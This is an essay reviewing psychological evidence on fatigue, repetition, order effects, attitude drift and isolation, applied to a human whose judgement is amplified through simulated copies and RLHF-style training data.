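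Andersson, Lindberg and colleagues (2025), in *No evidence for decision fatigue using large-scale field data from healthcare*, criticized earlier research for looking back through records for suitable patterns, usually without registering a plan in advance. They tested for decision fatigue in a large set of judgements by staff at a national telephone advice service, who decide how urgently callers need medical care, and found no evidence of it. This is stronger evidence than the parole study, because that study's main finding depends heavily on how the judges scheduled their cases. Their result doesn't rule out a small decline in other kinds of work.

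### Watching and reasoning

Most of a node's work, such as dividing up a question and combining the answers, is nothing like watching a clock. Hugh can also set his own pace, which Hemmerich and colleagues list among the factors that help people stay attentive.

Interesting work seems to give some protection. According to a report on 1950s research from the MRC Cognition and Brain Sciences Unit, people who had lost a night's sleep did worse than usual on long, dull tasks but not on complex or exciting ones. The National Academies Press chapter describes people who monitored 6 to 36 signal sources for several hours with little or no decline, although they missed many signals throughout.

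But complexity doesn't always help. In another experiment in the same chapter, people who watched three displays at once started to get worse almost immediately. Practice may matter more. After several hundred trials had made one kind of monitoring task automatic, people could keep it up steadily, and performance declined only on tasks that still needed deliberate attention. Careful reasoning always needs deliberate attention, so Hugh can't rely on an interesting question to keep him sharp.

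Hugh's work is most like Mackworth's task when he checks the answers he gets back, because few of them will be wrong. In the ten-level tree where each copy asks ten questions, copies who catch 95% of the bad answers keep the error rate at about 1 in 500, so each copy would see a bad answer about once in 50 sessions. If copies caught 85% instead, a drop about as large as the one in Mackworth's clock test, the answer at the top of the tree would be wrong about one time in ten.

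This probably overstates the danger, since ten answers in two hours aren't very monotonous and Hugh has a reason to read each one carefully. Hemmerich and colleagues mention a study in which people looking for cancer in mammograms didn't get worse at spotting it over time, perhaps because so much depended on their finding it.

The rarity of bad answers would still be a problem. People notice a smaller share of signals when signals are rare, but they do better if they first practiced with frequent ones. The designers could therefore have Hugh practice on answers with plenty of mistakes in them, give him a rest, and then take the snapshot, so that every copy would start out expecting mistakes. However, a suspicious Hugh would also reject more good answers, which would require extra sessions.

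### What session limit the evidence supports

The evidence favors checking in sessions of 20 or 30 minutes, or at least with regular breaks. For reasoning, fatigue alone gives little reason to stop Hugh after two hours, and sessions of three or four hours look reasonable. The designers could have one copy work on a proof all morning and fresh copies check it in short sessions.

Longer sessions also spend a smaller share of their time on reading earlier copies' notes. Suppose the notes take an hour to read, and a copy of Hugh works at full speed in the first hour, 90% in the second, 80% in the third, and so on, which is a much faster decline than the exam results suggest. A two-hour session then produces as much new work as 0.9 hours at full speed, or 0.45 per hour of session. A session of four or five hours produces 0.60 per hour, and one of eight hours about 0.53. So even with this fast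 decline, two hours is too short when there is an hour of notes to read. If there are no notes, the shortest session is the most productive per hour. This counts only the amount of work, and the designers might still prefer shorter sessions if late mistakes were especially hard to catch.

An experiment with ordinary people could test these numbers. Researchers would hire people to do a node's work for four hours at a time, with questions whose answers are known, and would plant some wrong answers among those the participants receive. They would randomize the order of the questions so that hard ones were as likely in the first hour as in the last. Before the final half-hour, they would give some participants a rest and offer others a bonus for accuracy. If only the rest helped, participants were probably exhausted, but if the bonus helped just as much, they had mostly lost interest. The sessions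 should be far enough apart that people don't also tire of the job over several weeks, as paid annotators might. Researchers could also test whether attention training, like that on meditation retreats, delays the decline.

If participants get 5% of questions wrong in the first hour, researchers need about 8,000 answers from that hour and another 8,000 from the fourth to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 6%. If each participant answers ten questions an hour, that takes about 800 four-hour sessions, or 3,200 hours of work.

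Testing how well people check answers would take much longer. The researchers would need about 140 planted mistakes in each of the two hours to detect a fall in the share caught from 95% to 85%. If one answer in 500 is wrong, as in the tree, participants would have to check about 70,000 answers in each of those hours. At ten answers an hour, that comes to 28,000 hours of work, or about a third of a career. Planting mistakes more often would shorten the experiment but make the mistakes easier to notice.

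## Whether repeating the same task degrades judgement

A copy of Hugh in the tree comes fresh to a question about fish, even if other copies have already answered a million like it. The real Hugh has to produce the training examples one after another. At two hours each, 10,000 examples would take him ten years of full-time work, and by the last few he may have a stock answer for half the questions and little interest in the rest.

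If Hugh was careless in one session in twenty, a faithful imitation of him will also be careless in one in twenty, and a tree of a million nodes will contain about 50,000 careless ones. To copy only a rested Hugh, somebody would have to know which of his sessions were bad.

### People who do the same small task for months

Hata, Krishna and colleagues (2016), in *A Glimpse Far into the Future*, examined about nine million pieces of work by crowdworkers, who do short online tasks for a small payment each. The work was collected over periods of three to nine months. The busiest 1% of the people describing pictures put in about 45 eight-hour days. Hata and colleagues found no large fall in quality, though they had expected fatigue to cause one.

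| Task | Workers studied | Accuracy at the start | Accuracy at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Describing parts of a picture | 657 of 2,674 | 97.9% | 96.6% |
| Writing questions and answers about pictures | 128 of 2,179 | 88.4% | 87.5% |
| Checking those questions and answers | 177 of 3,913 | 88.1% | 89.0% |

Workers also got about 25% faster at checking. The fall in the first row means mistakes rose from 2.1% to 3.4%. That increase would matter in a large tree, but it may be due to chance because workers varied so much.

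An answer counted as accurate here if most of the workers who checked it accepted it. About 7% of the people describing pictures, and 2% of those writing questions, lazily used phrases that would suit almost any picture, and these passed because they were true. Hugh could do the same by answering every ethical question with "it depends on what the person values". Nobody could mark that answer wrong, so the model would learn to give it too.

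### Who stays in the job

Everyone in the table had completed at least 100 tasks, or five to seven hours of work, so it leaves out anyone who became careless and quit before then. Hata and colleagues compared each remaining worker with their own earlier performance, so these workers' steadiness isn't a result of others quitting. But quitting may explain why so few of the remaining workers were careless.

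An experiment by Hata and colleagues with 1,134 workers supports this. They required some workers to get 96% of recent test questions right and others only 70%, and showed half of them their scores. Average accuracy was between 93% and 95% in every group, so the stricter standard didn't make people try harder, nor did the easier one make them careless. Of the 267 workers who faced the strict standard and could see their scores, 200 quit once they fell below it. By the fiftieth task, fewer than one in ten of all the workers were still working.

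Designers who want Hugh's judgement can't replace him in year three with someone who minds the work less, as a company that needs correct labels could. Even with a large group, the people who stay may differ from the group that started. The long-term workers in Hata and colleagues' data were older and more often women than crowdworkers in general, and a model trained mostly on their answers could reflect their opinions as well as their tolerance for repetitive work.

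### Declines that an average hides

*Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) looked at shorter sessions, in which 2,571 crowdworkers each sorted 200 small pictures into ten categories, such as cats and trucks. Average accuracy was about 95%, and only 18 people's accuracy fell by more than ten percentage points between the first hundred pictures and the second. Nine of those 18 still passed the attention checks, which are easy questions meant to catch people who aren't looking. One of the nine passed nine checks out of ten, even though their accuracy fell to roughly 15% for about twenty pictures before recovering.

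Experts' judgement can also get worse over a day of repetitive work. Mou and colleagues cite a workshop study in which 197 radiologists read mammograms. They correctly cleared about 83% of normal scans early in the morning and 72% late in the morning. In another study, of 117,402 reports by trainee radiologists, the trainees' wording moved further from their supervisors' final version as the day went on. It came closer again around lunchtime, though less so toward the end of the week. Wording is only a rough guide to accuracy, but the pattern suggests that a lunch break may not be enough to restore someone's judgement late in the week.

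Quality fell much further in a project where nobody dropped out. Abdulmumin, Matloga and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora*, had three students label 3,565 tweets in Setswana, a language of southern Africa, as positive, negative, neutral, mixed or unclear. They measured agreement with

κ = (P − 1/5) / (1 − 1/5),

where P is the share of pairs of labels that match and 1/5 is the share expected if people guessed among five labels. Over about ten weeks, κ fell from 0.92 in the first batch to 0.60 in the last. This means that two students agreed on about 94% of tweets at first and 68% by the end. Two of the three also began giving the same label many times in a row, as if on autopilot. The students had done most of their speeding up in the early batches, well before agreement fell, so working fast wasn't a useful warning sign.

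The timing of the work predicted agreement best. When all three students labeled a tweet within a minute of each other, κ was 0.98, and when they were more than a day apart, it was 0.65. Abdulmumin and colleagues suggest that people working at the same time read borderline cases in the same way. But students who labeled the same tweet within a minute may have been sitting together and talking. The later batches coincided with deadlines and exams, which probably made the students less attentive and their working hours less regular. Three people are too few to separate these causes, but their situation is closer to Hugh's than a crowdworker's is, because a crowdworker can leave.

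Short breaks, such as reading a comic, might help Hugh last ten years in the job without making his answers any better. *Inserting Micro-Breaks into Crowdsourcing Workflows* (Rzeszotarski, Chi and colleagues, 2013) reports an experiment in which 270 workers did one of three tasks, and some of them got a comic strip or a small gambling game between pieces of work. Among people rating Wikipedia articles, the regression implies that those given the game did about three times as many tasks as those without breaks, and those given the comic did four or five times as many. Among people identifying pictures in quick succession, the game roughly halved the amount of work they did. Neither kind of break changed accuracy significantly. The same four researchers developed the idea further, under the name "micro-diversions", in *And Now for Something Completely Different* (Dai, Rzeszotarski and colleagues,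 2015).

### When one judgement pulls on the next

Repetition can distort judgement before anybody gets tired. People tend to expect chance events to alternate more than they do, so after several heads in a row they feel that tails is due. This is the gambler's fallacy, and Chen, Moskowitz and Shue (2015), in *Decision-Making under the Gambler's Fallacy*, looked for it in people's everyday work. Their basic test was

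Yₜ = b₀ + b₁Yₜ₋₁ + controls + error,

where Yₜ is 1 if the person says yes to case t and 0 otherwise. If the order of the cases is random, the previous decision shouldn't matter and b₁ should be about zero. A negative b₁ means that people avoid giving the same answer twice.

Chen and colleagues found that a positive decision was less likely after another positive decision in all three settings they studied. American asylum judges grant about 30% of applications. Across some 150,000 decisions, judges were only half a percentage point less likely to grant an application if they had granted the previous one. But when Chen and colleagues left out judges who nearly always decided the same way and compared similar cases on the same day, the difference was 3.3 points. Judges who had just granted two applications in a row were 5.5 points less likely to grant the next than those who had just denied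 two.

Baseball umpires judge whether a pitch passed through the strike zone, and cameras record where it went. After calling a strike, umpires were 3.5 percentage points less likely to call the next pitch a strike if it was close to the edge of the zone, but only 0.2 points less likely if the call was obvious.

In an experiment in India, loan officers who earned the same for approving a bad loan as a good one were eight percentage points less likely to approve a loan if they had approved the previous one. When pay rewarded accuracy, this effect nearly disappeared, except among officers with moderate approval rates.

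Another explanation is that a strong case makes the next one look weak by comparison. Chen and colleagues found that the quality of the previous case made little difference once they accounted for the decision on it, but they said in the published version that they couldn't completely rule out this explanation.

Exact copies of Hugh would have this problem too, because a copy who checks ten answers makes ten judgements in a row. Copies made from the same snapshot tend to make the same mistakes, so two bad answers about housing make a third more likely. But a copy who has just rejected two may feel that the third is probably fine. The designers could warn Hugh about this before they take the snapshot. They could also give the same ten answers to three copies in different orders, so that the copies are less likely to let the same mistake through when they vote.

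### Tired people in preference data

Order effects do fairly little damage to training data if the cases come in random order. People lean toward no after a yes and toward yes after a no, so over thousands of cases these errors roughly cancel out. Fatigue may push their answers in the same direction every afternoon, in which case the errors would not cancel out.

This could affect the chatbots people use now. Companies train them partly through reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Annotators see two answers and choose the better one, and a reward model learns to predict their choices. The chatbot then learns to write answers that the reward model scores highly.

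Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, describe how an annotator's state could get into the reward model. An annotator in state s prefers answer A to answer B with probability

pₛ = σ(rₛ(A) − rₛ(B)),

where rₛ is how good an answer seems in that state and σ turns the difference into a probability. The reward model learns the average of pₛ over whatever states the annotators were in. Suppose rested annotators prefer a careful answer to a glib one 70% of the time, and tired annotators do so only 40% of the time. If 30% of the labels come from tired people, the average is 61%. A million more labels collected in the same way would make that figure more precise, but it would still be 61%. Once more than two-thirds of the labels come from tired people, the reward model starts to favor the glib answer.

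Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk offer this as a hypothesis, with a plan for testing it. Most public evidence of strain among annotators comes from people who screen harmful material, and much less comes from people who compare ordinary answers. The available datasets often include timestamps but usually leave out how long someone had been working, when they took breaks and what they had read before.

There is better evidence that careless or unstable answers can change the result, whatever causes them. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) took two RLHF datasets and removed the annotators who contradicted themselves most. This reversed the majority view of whether something was harmful for 18.6% of prompts and moved average ratings by more than 13 points on a 100-point scale. Some of those annotators may have been tired, but others may never have had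 a settled opinion or may have understood the question differently. Removing them also changes whose opinions are counted.

### Annotators who ask a chatbot

A bored annotator can now have a chatbot do the work. In *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?*, Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues (2026) surveyed 155 researchers, 100 of whom had paid crowdworkers to write free text. Of those 100, 44 had noticed answers that seemed to come from a language model, usually because the style was chatbot-like or the work was suspiciously fast. Most of the 44 had expected the problem, but six kept the answers in their data without any special treatment. Nine of the 155 researchers said they had used AI to fill in parts of the survey.

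These figures are counts of researchers, so they don't measure the share of answers that came from chatbots. Velutharambath and colleagues cite a 2023 estimate that 30–40% of crowdworkers used language models to produce text. They also cite a 2025 study in which 34% of participants on one platform said they had used language models to answer open-ended questions.

If Hugh did this, the designers would unknowingly train a model to imitate a chatbot instead of him. The chatbot's answers might be better than Hugh's when he is tired, but the tree is meant to define his own enlightened judgement. A varied group would also become less useful, because people who consult the same chatbot will tend to repeat its mistakes. The designers can give one employee a computer that has no access to a chatbot, but this is much harder to do for thousands of strangers working at home.

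### Keeping bad sessions out of the training data

The easiest precaution is to record when Hugh gave each answer, how long he had been working, when he last took a break and which questions came just before. Abdulmumin and colleagues also recommend finishing each batch within a short period and watching for long runs of the same label. For Hugh's written answers, the designers could watch for phrases that he repeats whatever the question. They should also randomize the order of the questions, so that one subject doesn't always come up late in the day.

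*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recommends calibration tasks and periodic audits to guard against annotators' labels changing over time. If each session includes one question with a known answer, comparing about 430 sessions from Hugh's first year with 430 from his last would give the designers an 80% chance of detecting a rise in his error rate from 5% to 10%. This doesn't work for matters of preference, which have no agreed right answer, as *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (2025) points out. For those, the designers could reword an old question, ask Hugh again and compare his two answers.

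Hugh should also be free to stop when he has had enough, without losing pay, since crowdworkers may stay accurate partly because they can stop when they want to. Working only two sessions a day would also help, but the 10,000 examples would then take twenty years.

Once the designers know which sessions were bad, they can delete them or keep everything, tell the model when each answer was written, and ask it to predict what Hugh would write early in the morning when he is rested. Mou and colleagues built a related system that tracks how often an expert has been right recently and stops sending them cases when their accuracy starts to fall. It did better than a system that ignored time, though only with simulated experts, some of whom declined more sharply than real ones do.

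Both methods can also discard answers that Hugh would want to keep. Suppose he says in his first year that it's fine to eat fish, and in his sixth year that it isn't. He may have changed his answer because he was tired or because he had spent five years thinking about the question, and the designers would have to ask him which.

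## Whether thinking alone changes people's values

If Hugh's answer about fish changes between his first year and his sixth, the thinking itself may be the cause. Psychologists have found that when people think about something without learning anything new about it, their opinions tend to become slightly stronger in whichever direction they already leaned. The people in these studies usually thought for only a few minutes at a time.

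### A minute and a half of thought

The psychologist Abraham Tesser ran many of the early experiments. In *Thought and Number of Cognitions as Determinants of Attitude Change*, Tesser and Cowan (1975) gave 64 students descriptions of made-up people, each four or eight adjectives long. The students rated 30 of these people from −7 (dislike strongly) to +7 (like strongly). For each student, the experimenters picked two people the student had moderately liked and two the student had moderately disliked. The student reread each description, handed it back, spent 90 seconds either thinking about that person or filling in an unrelated questionnaire, and then rated the person again.

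Students who had been thinking gave a more extreme rating than before in 52% of cases, compared with 39% for those who had filled in the questionnaire. They liked the likeable people more and the unlikeable people less. But thinking had an effect only when the description had four adjectives, not eight. With four, ratings moved about half a point further from zero after thinking, and about a third of a point back toward zero after the questionnaire.

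Tesser's explanation was that people fill gaps in what they know with thoughts that suit their first impression. A student who reads that someone is honest and cheerful assumes they are generous too, and likes them more. A description with eight adjectives leaves fewer gaps to fill. In an earlier experiment, people who had time to think about a partner listed more thoughts that matched their first impression. But Tesser and Cowan's students listed much the same thoughts in both conditions. Tesser and Cowan suspected the lists were a poor measure, since the students had unlimited time to write them and could keep thinking as they wrote.

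*Cognitive complexity and the affects of thought on attitude change*, a later study, also found evidence against Tesser's explanation. Under that explanation, people who think about others in more complex ways should have polarized more, but they didn't. The study suggested that the effect was weaker and less general than it had seemed.

The effect also can't continue at the same rate. At half a point every 90 seconds, a student who moderately liked someone would reach the top of the scale in about ten minutes. *A self-validation perspective on the mere thought effect* (Tormala, Leone and Clarkson, 2011) found that the effect reversed when people had too much time. They struggled to come up with more thoughts, which seems to have made them less confident in the ones they already had.

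In other experiments, people who feared being wrong spent more of the time on thoughts against their own view. Their attitudes became milder if they accepted those thoughts and more extreme if they found answers to them. So the choice of Hugh matters here too, since a person who worries about being wrong may at least consider the other side.

A two-hour limit doesn't prevent an effect that appears within two minutes, and copies made from the same snapshot would all tend to move in the same direction.

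The solitary thinker also keeps returning to the same subjects. Downing, Judd and Brauer (1992) suspected that people's attitudes become more extreme each time they express them. They thought that seeing something repeatedly could have the same effect if people silently judge it each time. If so, a thinker who has judged the eating of fish ten thousand times may feel strongly about it without having found any new reason to. The real Hugh could have the same problem after years of writing training examples.

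These experiments show that thought can strengthen an opinion without new evidence, but we can learn very little from them about how far it could change a value that someone has held for thirty years. Liking a stranger described by four adjectives is very different from valuing honesty or caring about animals. The students had also held their opinions for only a few minutes and had no reason to defend them.

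### Reading evidence on both sides

A thinker with a good library will also read things that challenge what they believe. In a 1979 experiment, Charles Lord, Lee Ross and Mark Lepper chose 24 students who firmly supported the death penalty and 24 who firmly opposed it. Each student read about two invented studies, one finding that the death penalty deters murder and one finding that it doesn't. They saw each study's result first, then read about its methods and what critics had said. As they read, they rated how much their views had changed, on a scale from −8 to 8.

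The supporters rated the study that favored the death penalty 3.1 points higher than the other for how well it was conducted. The opponents rated the other study 1.8 points higher. Psychologists call this biased assimilation. At the end, the supporters said they had moved 1.5 points further toward the death penalty, and the opponents said they had moved 1.7 points further against it.

When the students had seen only the results, both groups reported moving toward whatever each study had found. After they read the methods and criticisms, the groups moved apart, and supporters reported more support even after the study that contradicted their view. This is worrying for long deliberation, because someone with unlimited time can find something wrong with almost any study.

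Guess and Coppock (2020), in *Does Counter-Attitudinal Information Cause Backlash?*, repeated the procedure with 118 people and got very similar results, but interpreted them differently. The participants had estimated how much their own views changed. According to Guess and Coppock, none of the researchers who instead compared people's stated views before and after found polarization. Also, every participant in 1979 had read both studies, so nobody knew what they would have thought after reading something else.

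One of the replications they cite, Kuhn and Lao's *Effects of Evidence on Attitudes* (1996), is less absolute. Kuhn and Lao concluded that mixed evidence sometimes pushes people from a moderate view to an extreme one, but not often. Other people only went from no opinion to a moderate one, which Kuhn and Lao thought was better described as "articulating a position". Biased assimilation seems more robust. Miller, McHoskey and colleagues (1993) found a substantial amount of it in people's reactions to essays on two controversial issues.

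Guess and Coppock also ran three larger experiments in which chance decided what each person saw. In the first, 2,122 Americans saw evidence for or against gun control, or no evidence, less than two weeks after the mass shooting in Orlando in 2016. Their views hardly moved. The second used videos about the minimum wage and the third used studies of the death penalty like those from 1979. (*Errata On Guess and Coppock (2020)* corrects the number of participants in these two to 1,169 and 686, without changing the conclusions.)

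Across the three experiments, 23 of 24 estimates were in the direction of the information. For example, opponents of a higher minimum wage wanted it about 60 cents higher after two videos in favor, and supporters wanted it about $1.70 lower after two videos against, compared with people who saw one video on each side. Wood and Porter (2018) tested factual corrections on 52 political issues with more than 10,100 participants and found none that moved people in the opposite direction.

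These are averages, so a minority could have moved the other way, as Guess and Coppock acknowledge. In the minimum wage experiment, opinions were more spread out after one of the mixed pairs of videos than after neutral ones. This may be because some people moved away from what they heard, or just because some moved further than others.

Even someone who never reacts against evidence can become nearly certain of a view on balanced evidence if they judge that evidence unevenly. Suppose Hugh reads 2,000 equally good studies, half for his view and half against. He accepts 80% of those that support him and 60% of those that don't. Each study he accepts shifts his odds by a factor of 1.1 toward the side it supports, and the studies he rejects don't change them. He accepts 200 more studies for his view than against it, so if he started with even odds, he ends up with odds of 1.1^200, or about 190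 million to 1, in favor of his view.

A copy who reads ten of these studies accepts four on one side and three on the other, and reaches odds of only 1.1 to 1. That hardly matters for one copy, but if other copies combine two hundred such reports, they get back to odds of 190 million to 1. A reset therefore helps only if somebody also checks the studies that Hugh rejected. Removing the studies' conclusions before Hugh judges their methods would help more, since he couldn't tell which side a study was on.

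### Whether trained philosophers do better

Designers might not avoid these problems by choosing someone trained to reason about values. In *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?*, Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012) gave philosophers and other people pairs of moral cases in different orders. The order affected the philosophers' judgements about as much as everyone else's.

Their follow-up study, *Philosophers’ Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection*, included 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy and 921 with graduate degrees in other subjects. Participants read versions of the trolley problem, in which a runaway boxcar is about to kill five people. In one version, someone saves the five by flipping a switch that sends the boxcar down a track where it kills one person instead. In another, someone saves them by pushing a hiker into its path. The two actions were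 rated equally good or bad by 24% of participants when the switch case came first and by 45% when the pushing case came first.

Order affected the philosophers as much as it did the other academics. Claiming expertise on these problems, or having a stable opinion about them beforehand, didn't reduce the effect. Ethicists seemed slightly more affected than other philosophers, but that difference could easily be chance.

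Wording had a bigger effect. Participants chose between saving some people for certain and gambling on saving everyone or no one. Among philosophers, 79% chose the gamble when the options mentioned how many people would die, compared with 32% when the same options mentioned how many would be saved. The figures for other academics were 83% and 43%.

Schwitzgebel and Cushman also told half the participants to consider arguments on both sides and other ways of describing each case, and made them wait at least 15 seconds before answering. These participants took about twice as long, typically 98 seconds instead of 49 on the first trolley case, but the extra reflection didn't reduce the effects of order or wording. According to Daily Nous' *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments*, later research has confirmed that philosophers are as prone to order effects as other people.

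The result is some evidence about long reflection, even though a minute and a half is far shorter than ten thousand years. Many of the philosophers already knew these cases well, and 40% said they had settled views on the trolley problem, presumably after thinking about it for far longer than a minute. The result is also a small measured example of Carlsmith's point that the order in which people learn things may affect what they end up valuing.

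It's less clear whether order changes people's general principles. In the 2012 study, the order of the cases affected whether philosophers accepted the doctrine of double effect, which says that killing someone as a means of saving others is worse than killing someone as a side effect. The follow-up didn't find this effect, with 59% accepting the doctrine after one order and 62% after the other. But it did find that the choice of cases affected whether philosophers endorsed a different principle. Some participants read a version in which somebody drops a person into the boxcar's path by pulling a lever instead of pushing them. Of the philosophers who read the lever version, 32% said it was better to harm someone face to face than from a distance, compared with 22% of those who read about the push.

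If a deliberator builds a theory on principles like these, an accident of order could still affect it centuries later. In a tree, the designers could give each order to half the copies, which would at least reveal the problem. They would then have to decide what to do with two different answers from the same Hugh.

### How much people change over sixty years

The only long deliberations anyone has observed are ordinary lives. In *Personality Stability From Age 14 to Age 77 Years*, Harris, Brett and colleagues (2016) followed up Scottish children born in 1936. Around 1950, teachers rated 1,208 of them on six characteristics, such as conscientiousness and stability of moods. Of these, 174 rated themselves on the same characteristics at about age 77 and asked someone who knew them well to rate them too.

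Harris and colleagues measured stability with a correlation, which is 1 if the early scores predict the later ones perfectly and 0 if they don't help. They found no significant correlation across the 63 years for any of the six characteristics, or for an overall score they called dependability. When they tried to correct for differences between raters with a more complicated analysis, they found some stability in people's moods and possibly in their conscientiousness.

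The study probably understates how stable people were. A teacher compares a child with the rest of the class, while a spouse sixty years later knows the same person at home. If the two would only partly agree about someone on the same day, the correlation between their ratings will be low even if nobody changes. The people who took part at 77 had also been more dependable than average as children, and it's harder to predict differences within a group of similar people.

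Harris and colleagues describe other studies that found more stability. In a group of men who were middle-aged in 1947, scores on 13 personality scales that year correlated between 0.28 and 0.74 with scores thirty years later. Among Harvard graduates tested at about 22 and again at about 67, the correlations for three traits were between 0.19 and 0.38. The middle-aged men are probably a better guide to an adult thinker than schoolchildren are.

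None of these studies measured values directly, and someone can become more cheerful and better organized without changing their mind about what matters. Studies of values tend to be much shorter. Taciano Milfont and colleagues (2016) followed New Zealanders for three years, and Michele Vecchione and colleagues (2016) followed young Italians for eight. In both studies, people who held a value more strongly than others at the start mostly still did at the end.

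### Extending a ten-year result to a century

Suppose researchers measure how much adults care about strangers, and the scores correlate at 0.8 with the same people's scores a decade later. If this repeats every decade, and each decade's changes depend only on people's scores at its start, the correlations multiply. After a century, the correlation is 0.8^10, or about 0.11, so the original scores explain about 1% of the differences between people's scores at that point.

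Alternatively, part of what makes people differ may never change. Let s be the permanent share of the variation, and let the rest fade by a factor a each decade. After t decades the correlation is

r(t) = s + (1 − s)aᵗ.

In the first case, s = 0 and a = 0.8. If half the variation is permanent, s = 0.5, and a must be 0.6 to give the same 0.8 after ten years.

| Time | Correlation if each decade multiplies the last | Correlation if half the variation is permanent |
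|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 20 years | 0.64 | 0.68 |
| 30 years | 0.51 | 0.61 |
| 60 years | 0.26 | 0.52 |
| 100 years | 0.11 | 0.50 |
| 10,000 years | practically zero | 0.50 |

A ten-year study can't distinguish these two cases. To have an 80% chance of telling them apart, researchers would need to follow about 1,600 people for twenty years, 400 for thirty, or 85 for sixty, even if they knew the ten-year figure exactly. The correlations for the middle-aged men varied so widely that they fit either column.

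Chris Fraley and Brent Roberts (2005) used models of this kind to study continuity in personality. If random events are the only influence, the correlation keeps falling toward zero. If something constant also acts on people all their lives, the correlation levels off above zero. Their work suggests that constant influences matter in ordinary lives, but these could include a person's genes, body, job and family. A simulated thinker may have no job or family, and could choose a different body. The permanent half might then have depended on circumstances that the designers removed.

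Measurement error makes the extrapolation even harder. Suppose two tests a week apart would correlate only 0.85 because the questionnaire is imprecise. The correlation between people's real attitudes across a decade is then 0.8/0.85, or 0.94. Even if no part of those attitudes is permanent, their correlation after a century would be 0.55, and the measured correlation would be 0.46. That's almost the same as in the half-permanent case, but here the correlation keeps falling and is practically zero long before ten thousand years.

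A correlation can also miss the change that designers would worry about most, because it only compares people with one another. Suppose three people score 8, 7 and 6 on concern for strangers, and ten years later they score 4, 3 and 2. The correlation is exactly 1, although all three care much less. If long thinking makes everybody colder, researchers who report only correlations would conclude that people's values are perfectly stable. Copies of a single person would all start with the same values, so researchers could not rank them and would have to measure how far the average moves.

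### Whether the earlier person would accept the change

If the average did move, that wouldn't show whether the change was drift, because loneliness and a good argument could both lead to the same questionnaire answers, as in Anna's two histories.

The earlier person would have to judge the change, but in a real study that person no longer exists. Researchers could instead use other people who started with the same values. They would measure everyone's views on subjects such as animals, punishment and duties to strangers, then randomly assign some people to spend 100 hours over a few months thinking about those subjects, with access to a library. The others would spend the same time on unrelated puzzles. The thinkers would record what they read, who they talked to, and when their views began to change.

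Afterwards, the researchers would show each thinker's record to people from the puzzle group who had given similar answers at the start, and ask them whether they would be willing to change in the same way. This is much closer to the test for an endorsed change than asking the thinkers themselves, who may approve of their new values simply because they now hold them.

The researchers would also need to test whether the judges can recognize bad influences. If everyone consented to some deception, they could give a few thinkers a discussion partner who sulks whenever they defend a certain view. If the judges approve of these thinkers' changes in values as often as they approve of other thinkers' changes, their approval is weak evidence that a change is good.

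Reading the records might also convert the judges, as reading the novel would have converted the altruist. The researchers could show some judges only a summary of how the change happened, without the arguments, and compare their verdicts with those of judges who read everything. But the judges who read only the summary couldn't tell whether the arguments were any good.

To detect an average shift of a fifth of a standard deviation, the study would need about 390 people in each group. The thinkers would spend a combined 39,000 hours, about half the working hours in one career. Meditation retreats are a rough version of the first half of this experiment, because people sometimes return from them with a different outlook. But researchers rarely ask anyone with the old outlook to judge the new one.

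## What long isolation and monotony do to people

People who spend 100 hours thinking over a few months still go home to their friends and family. A simulated thinker at the start of a ten-thousand-year deliberation might go years with no company and little new to look at. Nobody has lived like that for anywhere near as long, but some people have spent months confined alone or with the same few companions.

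In June 2010, six men entered sealed rooms in Moscow and stayed for 520 days to simulate a trip to Mars and back. *Psychological and Behavioral Changes during Confinement in a 520-Day Simulated Interplanetary Mission* (Basner, Dinges and colleagues, 2014) reports the results of weekly questionnaires about mood, depression and conflicts, a short test of reaction speed, and sleep recordings from wrist monitors. The space agencies had picked healthy men and trained them together. The men had a working week, helped with dozens of experiments and were free to leave, though none did.

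Two of the six showed no signs of trouble. Two others drifted from the crew's timetable, one by taking long naps and the other by living on a 25-hour day. For a fifth of the mission, one or both of them were asleep while the rest were awake, or awake while the rest were asleep. The fifth man found it harder and harder to fall asleep, and he accounted for 64% of the crew's lapses on the reaction test. The sixth reported symptoms of depression in 93% of weeks, although they amounted to mild or moderate depression in only eight weeks out of 74.

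The crew may have fared worse than they reported. Before the mission, the sixth man had scored lowest on a test of how much people try to make a good impression, so he may just have been the most honest.

Most of these problems appeared early and then persisted, so Basner and colleagues think a much shorter trial could identify vulnerable people. Such a trial would help designers choose Hugh, but it wouldn't tell them much about his risk of breaking down over centuries. The six men spent a total of about eight and a half years in confinement without a serious breakdown, but the risk could still be as high as 30% a year. Researchers would have to confine about 2,100 such men for 520 days and see no breakdowns to be 95% confident that the risk was below 1 in 1,000 a year. A thinker without backups needs the risk to be as low as about 1 in 95,000 a year.

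### Antarctic winters and solitary caves

Crews at Concordia, a French-Italian research station in Antarctica, spend the winter in darkness at around −50°C, and nobody can reach them for months. Sandal, van de Vijver and Smith (2018) followed 27 people there for about ten months in *Psychological Hibernation in Antarctica*. The researchers expected people to feel worse in midwinter and to switch from solving problems to avoiding them.

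People did less to solve their problems, but also less to avoid them, distract themselves or cheer themselves up. Positive feelings fell in midwinter and then recovered, while negative feelings stayed low throughout. Sandal and colleagues call this "psychological hibernation", though they note that people may have been reluctant to admit distress. Earlier researchers described an "Antarctic stare", in which people became absent-minded and their attention drifted.

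Hibernation would be bad for a deliberation, though it may be a sensible way to get through a winter. A thinker in that state might say he felt fine and keep answering questions without caring much about the answers, so checkers who looked only for distress would miss it.

The cause of the midwinter slump is unclear. Darkness and cold both affect mood, but midwinter is also the third quarter of the stay, when people realize how much is still left. Basner and colleagues found no third-quarter slump in Moscow, which makes darkness and cold more likely causes. If knowing how much is left does matter, the slump could last a very long time for somebody with thousands of years to go.

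Reports from other Antarctic stations vary a lot. According to *Antarctica challenges the new horizons in predictive, preventive, personalized medicine*, about 95% of the team at a Ukrainian station had bad sleep, headaches or low mood in winter, compared with half in other seasons. These were mostly everyday symptoms. The review *Psychological monitoring in isolated, confined, and extreme environments* reports that only "a substantial minority" of winter staff have clinically significant mood problems, and warns that monthly questionnaires can miss short episodes.

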